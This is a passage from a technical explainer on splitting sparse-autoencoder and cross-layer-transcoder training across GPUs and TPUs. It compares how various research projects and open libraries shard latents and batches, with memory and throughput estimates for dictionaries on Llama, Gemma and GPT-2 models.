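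McDougall and colleagues also avoid any exchange between devices when selecting active latents. For BatchTopK, each of S shards keeps its own B × k/S largest values. With plain TopK and k = 128, an equal quota for each of eight shards would replace about 12 of each token's true top 128 latents if those latents were spread at random across the shards. BatchTopK's quota covers the whole batch, so it would replace far fewer per token. Each shard holds a slice of every layer's latents, so the number of active latents can vary between layers. McDougall and colleagues observe that this number tends to rise through the network and drop near the end.

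If the missing competition turns out to be a problem, they suggest sending every shard the full list of selected latents and having it ignore those it does not hold. This would multiply the number of decoder lookups by S, which would be slow in JAX, the Google library they use.

To shorten these runs, McDougall and colleagues initialize the multi-layer dictionaries with latents from trained single-layer ones. They skip latents that closely resemble one already chosen from an earlier layer, then lower the target number of active latents over 50,000 steps.

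The report does not give the chip type, the number of devices, the number of latent shards or the step time for any multi-layer dictionary. It also does not make clear whether a cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 3 1B has 262,144 latents in total or per layer. In fp32, the decoder would take 29 GiB if that is the total and 760 GiB if it is the number per layer. The total seems more likely, because the starting procedure picks only some of each single-layer dictionary's latents.

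The report is also inconsistent about the sparse kernels. The introduction says they make the arithmetic grow roughly linearly with the number of layers instead of quadratically. The appendix says that multi-layer dictionaries were typically trained with BatchTopK and the kernels, then converted to JumpReLU. But it also presents the kernels as an experiment and says that the release includes only JumpReLU dictionaries. The announcement describes every dictionary as JumpReLU trained with a penalty on the number of active latents, which BatchTopK does not need.

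## How do open-source projects divide the work?

Open-source projects mostly document training on one GPU or on a single machine with eight, with far less storage than Google used. Some split the latents of one dictionary across the GPUs, some split the batch, and some train a different dictionary on each GPU.

### Llama Scope

*Llama Scope* contains 256 dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B, whose activations have 4,096 numbers. Each of four places in each of the 32 layers has one dictionary with 32,768 latents and one with 131,072. *Llama Scope* reports that a mixed parallelism approach, which splits the dictionary, but not the language model, across GPUs, significantly reduced the memory bottleneck.

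1. Each GPU runs its own full copy of Llama on different text and puts the activations in its own buffer.
2. For each training step, each GPU draws a small batch from its buffer.
3. An all-gather joins these batches, so that every GPU has all the tokens.
4. The GPUs carry out the step with latent sharding.

When training has used half of the buffer, the language model refills it and the GPU reshuffles it. The researchers split the work this way because generating activations is slow but needs little memory, while each dictionary training step is fast but needs a lot of memory for the dictionary and its gradients.

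The host sends only text to the devices, so the activations, which take 8 KiB per token in bf16, never cross the host-to-device link. The link is therefore not a limit here, although it led Lieberum and colleagues to split the batch for their narrowest dictionaries.

The written description gives no GPU count or measured saving, but the saving was probably modest at these widths. In bf16, which the project used for all computations, the weights, gradient and moments of a 131,072-latent dictionary take 8 GiB. Splitting them across eight GPUs would leave 1 GiB on each, next to a 15 GiB copy of Llama, so the total per GPU would fall from 23 GiB to 16 GiB. The researchers say that one A100, an older Nvidia data-center GPU, is enough to train dictionaries on a model of this size.

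They estimate that storing the activations in advance would have required about 2 TB of disk and a read speed of at least 500 MB per second. At 8 KiB per token, that speed is about 61,000 tokens per second. But generating activations during training means generating the same activations twice to train two dictionaries of different widths for the same place in the model.

Two details of the recipe affect the traffic between GPUs. The researchers found that dead latents were rarely a problem and left out the auxiliary loss, so the GPUs don't need to sum a second reconstruction. The K-annealing schedule increases traffic at first because k starts at D, or 4,096, and falls over the first 10% of training, to 50 in one of their tests. With the exact selection method, eight GPUs and 4,096 tokens in fp32, each GPU would gather 512 MiB of candidates at the start and about 6 MiB at k = 50. With 32,768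 latents, each GPU would hold 4,096 of them, so the first steps would gather every pre-activation.

### What the libraries support

Three open libraries train ordinary SAEs: SAELens (*Training Sparse Autoencoders*), EleutherAI's library (*Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders*) and OpenMOSS's llamascopium. Three more train cross-layer transcoders: *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), *Cross-Layer Coding* (Tigges, 2025) and *Crosslayer Transcoder* (Goreg12345).

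| Library | Splits one dictionary's latents | Splits the batch | Different dictionary on each GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAELens (2025 documentation) | no option described | no option described | possible with separate runs |
| EleutherAI's sparsify | no option described | yes, by default | yes, for different layers |
| OpenMOSS | yes | yes | possible with separate runs |
| CLT-Forge | yes | yes, also with FSDP | possible with separate runs |
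| *Cross-Layer Coding* | yes | no | possible with separate runs |
| Goreg12345's library | yes, communication not yet optimized | yes | possible with separate runs |

The SAELens maintainers say a single A100 can train a decent dictionary in hours. They also warn that SAEs often train badly with the bf16 data type, and say they don't know why. The Goodfire experiment used the same library and found no such problem in its probing scores, so the two reports may concern different settings.

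Of the three SAE libraries, only OpenMOSS's has documented support for splitting a single dictionary's latents. The user sets the number of data shards and the number of latent shards, and their product must equal the number of processes. The same two settings control the jobs that generate activations and analyze finished dictionaries. OpenMOSS's examples use Pythia-160M, a very small language model, so they show how to launch a run but not how well the code scales.

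### One dictionary per GPU

When each GPU trains a different dictionary, the GPUs exchange no gradients, reconstructions or top-k candidates, because one dictionary's update doesn't depend on any other's.

By default, EleutherAI's sparsify copies every dictionary to every GPU, which EleutherAI calls "simple, but very memory inefficient." For training on many layers, EleutherAI recommends an option that assigns the dictionaries for different layers to different GPUs. This option requires the number of GPUs to evenly divide the number of layers.

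EleutherAI's example command trains a dictionary for every second layer of Llama 3 8B on eight GPUs, so each GPU holds two of the sixteen dictionaries. EleutherAI says this takes at most 48 GB per GPU. If each dictionary has 131,072 latents, as in its published set for this model, and the run uses Adam in fp32, two dictionaries need 32 GiB for weights, gradients and moments. The language model takes another 7.5 GiB in 8-bit precision, which leaves 5 to 8 GiB for intermediate values. Copying all sixteen dictionaries to every GPU would take 256 GiB on each.

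Each GPU still needs the activations from the layers it trains on. If every GPU ran the language model on all the text, they would all repeat the same work. If each ran it on an eighth of the text instead, it would have to send the other layers' activations to the GPUs that train on them. With 4,096 tokens per step, a GPU would receive 28 MiB in bf16 for each of its dictionaries, which is small for a device-to-device link.

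There is little reason to split dictionaries across GPUs when each one fits on a single GPU. A team with eight GPUs that wants eight dictionaries can train one on each GPU in the time one GPU takes to train one dictionary. If the team instead splits each dictionary's latents across all eight GPUs and trains the dictionaries one after another, each run is at most eight times faster, so the total time is no shorter, and communication between GPUs adds to it. Latent sharding helps when a team needs one result quickly or when a dictionary is too wide for one GPU.

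With D = 4,096, the weights, gradient and two moments take 128 KiB per latent in fp32, so an 80 GiB GPU could hold at most 655,360 latents, leaving no room for pre-activations or a language model. With bf16 weights and gradient and int8 moments, each latent takes 48 KiB, and the limit rises to about 1.7 million.

### Cross-layer transcoders

Most of the open code for splitting latents across GPUs comes from work on cross-layer transcoders, whose many decoders can exceed one GPU's memory even with a moderate number of latents per layer.

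*Cross-Layer Coding* supports only latent sharding. In a run on several GPUs, the library turns off data sharding and sends every GPU the same tokens. It can also reduce the number of weights by having each layer's latents use one decoder for all the layers they write to. For GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, an ordinary cross-layer transcoder needs 12 encoders and 78 decoders. Sharing reduces this to 12 of each, which removes 73% of the weights. The reduction grows with the number of layers, but a latent can no longer have a different direction in each layer, except through optional scales and offsets.

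Draye and colleagues trained a larger one, on Llama 3.2 1B. It has 65,536 latents for each of 16 layers, or 1,048,576 in total. The run took 17 hours and 35 minutes on one machine with eight 80 GB H100s and covered 307 million tokens in batches of 8,192.

The paper's count of 27.4 billion parameters is for a wider version of the model, with 48 latents per activation dimension instead of the 32 in the actual run. By the same formula, the trained model has 18.3 billion parameters. The formula counts decoders only for later layers. If each layer's latents also write to their own layer, as in *Cross-Layer Coding*, the total is 20.4 billion.

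The 18.3 billion weights, with their gradient and moments, take 272 GiB in fp32 and 136 GiB in bf16, so data parallelism would not fit on an 80 GB GPU in either format. Latent sharding reduces the total per GPU to 34 GiB in fp32 and 17 GiB in bf16. The precision in the actual run was between the two, because the recommended settings in LLM-Interp's *CLT-Forge* repository are bf16 for the weights and activations and 32 bits for the "gradient states".

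Draye and colleagues also found that, as the number of latents grew, latent sharding used much less memory per GPU than data parallelism and had higher throughput. This is expected, since the gradient in the million-latent run has 68 times as many values as the reconstruction. The researchers judged FSDP suboptimal for this architecture and found that it also ran into memory limits at larger scales.

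Their library exploits sparsity even though the number of active latents varies with JumpReLU. For each token, it looks up and sums the decoder vectors of only the active latents. This is faster than a full matrix multiplication only when fewer than about 20 latents are active for dictionaries with 8 latents per activation dimension, or fewer than about 100 for those with 32. The library tracks the number of active latents during training and switches to the lookup method when the number falls below the threshold. In the Llama run, the average dropped below 100 about a third of the way through, so the earlier steps used full matrix multiplication. McDougall and colleagues, who trained on TPUs, saw no such benefit for JumpReLU.

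The host link was probably not a bottleneck, because each GPU needs about 1 GiB per batch (the inputs and outputs of all 16 layers in bf16) and an update took about 1.7 seconds. Disk space was a greater concern. Draye and colleagues stored the activations in int8 with further compression, which cut the cache from about 20 TB to about 4 TB. The int8 format introduced a 12.5% reconstruction error. They reported good overall scores for the trained transcoder, but Yeung found with other compressed activations that such scores can miss changes in individual latents.

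At about 4,850 tokens per second, training on the 16 billion tokens that Lieberum and colleagues used for their widest dictionaries would take 38 days. The run is therefore much better evidence that a million latents fit on eight GPUs than that a small team can train them to the same standard. The other million-latent run described here, by chanind-goodfire on a single H100, was even shorter, at 200 steps.

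### Four million latents on eight GPUs

Suppose a team has eight 80 GiB GPUs and wants to train a single dictionary with 4,194,304 latents for a model with D = 4,096, such as Llama 3.1 8B. The dictionary has 34.4 billion weights, which take 128 GiB in fp32. The weights, gradient and moments together take 512 GiB in fp32, or 192 GiB with bf16 weights and gradient and int8 moments.

The table shows what each GPU would hold with a batch of 4,096 tokens. The FSDP figures include the full matrix that a GPU has to gather, along with its gradient.

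| Arrangement | Weights, gradient and moments, fp32 | The same, bf16 with int8 moments | One array of pre-activations, fp32 / bf16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole dictionary on one GPU | 512 GiB | 192 GiB | 64 / 32 GiB |
| Data parallelism (8 × 1) | 512 GiB | 192 GiB | 8 / 4 GiB |
| FSDP | 192 GiB | 88 GiB | 8 / 4 GiB |
| 2 data shards × 4 latent shards | 128 GiB | 48 GiB | 8 / 4 GiB |
| 8 latent shards (1 × 8) | 64 GiB | 24 GiB | 8 / 4 GiB |

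Only the layout with eight latent shards fits in fp32, and it leaves 16 GiB for everything else. Keeping eight arrays of pre-activations, as the Goodfire code seems to do, would take another 64 GiB. Processing the batch in pieces of 512 tokens would reduce that to 8 GiB, for a total of 72 GiB. The 15 GiB language model still wouldn't fit, so the team would have to generate the activations first and read them from disk. Activations for a billion tokens take up about 8 TB in bf16.

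Low precision leaves enough memory to generate activations during training, as in *Llama Scope*. With int8 moments, eight latent shards and eight bf16 arrays, each GPU would need 24 + 32 + 15 = 71 GiB. Storing the moments in bf16 is safer, because int8 moments caused errors on large activations in the Goodfire experiment, but it adds 8 GiB per GPU. The total of 79 GiB leaves too little spare memory, but processing the batch in two halves would reduce it to 63 GiB. With BatchTopK, the two halves would need a common cutoff.

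The layout with two data shards and four latent shards would also fit in low precision if the batch were cut into smaller pieces, but it has no clear advantage. The GPUs would have to sum 16 GiB of bf16 gradients per update to halve a batch that takes only 32 MiB. In OpenMOSS's library, the better layout corresponds to one data shard and eight latent shards.

A step would take roughly 0.45 seconds, based on Goodfire's measurement for 524,288 latents on one H100, scaled up for the larger D. At that speed, training on 500 million tokens would take about 15 hours and 16 billion about three weeks, plus the time to generate activations.

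With the same memory per GPU, the team could instead train eight dictionaries of 524,288 latents, one for each of eight layers. This would avoid nearly all the communication and cover more of the language model, but each layer would have an eighth as many latents, so rare concepts would be less likely to get their own latent.
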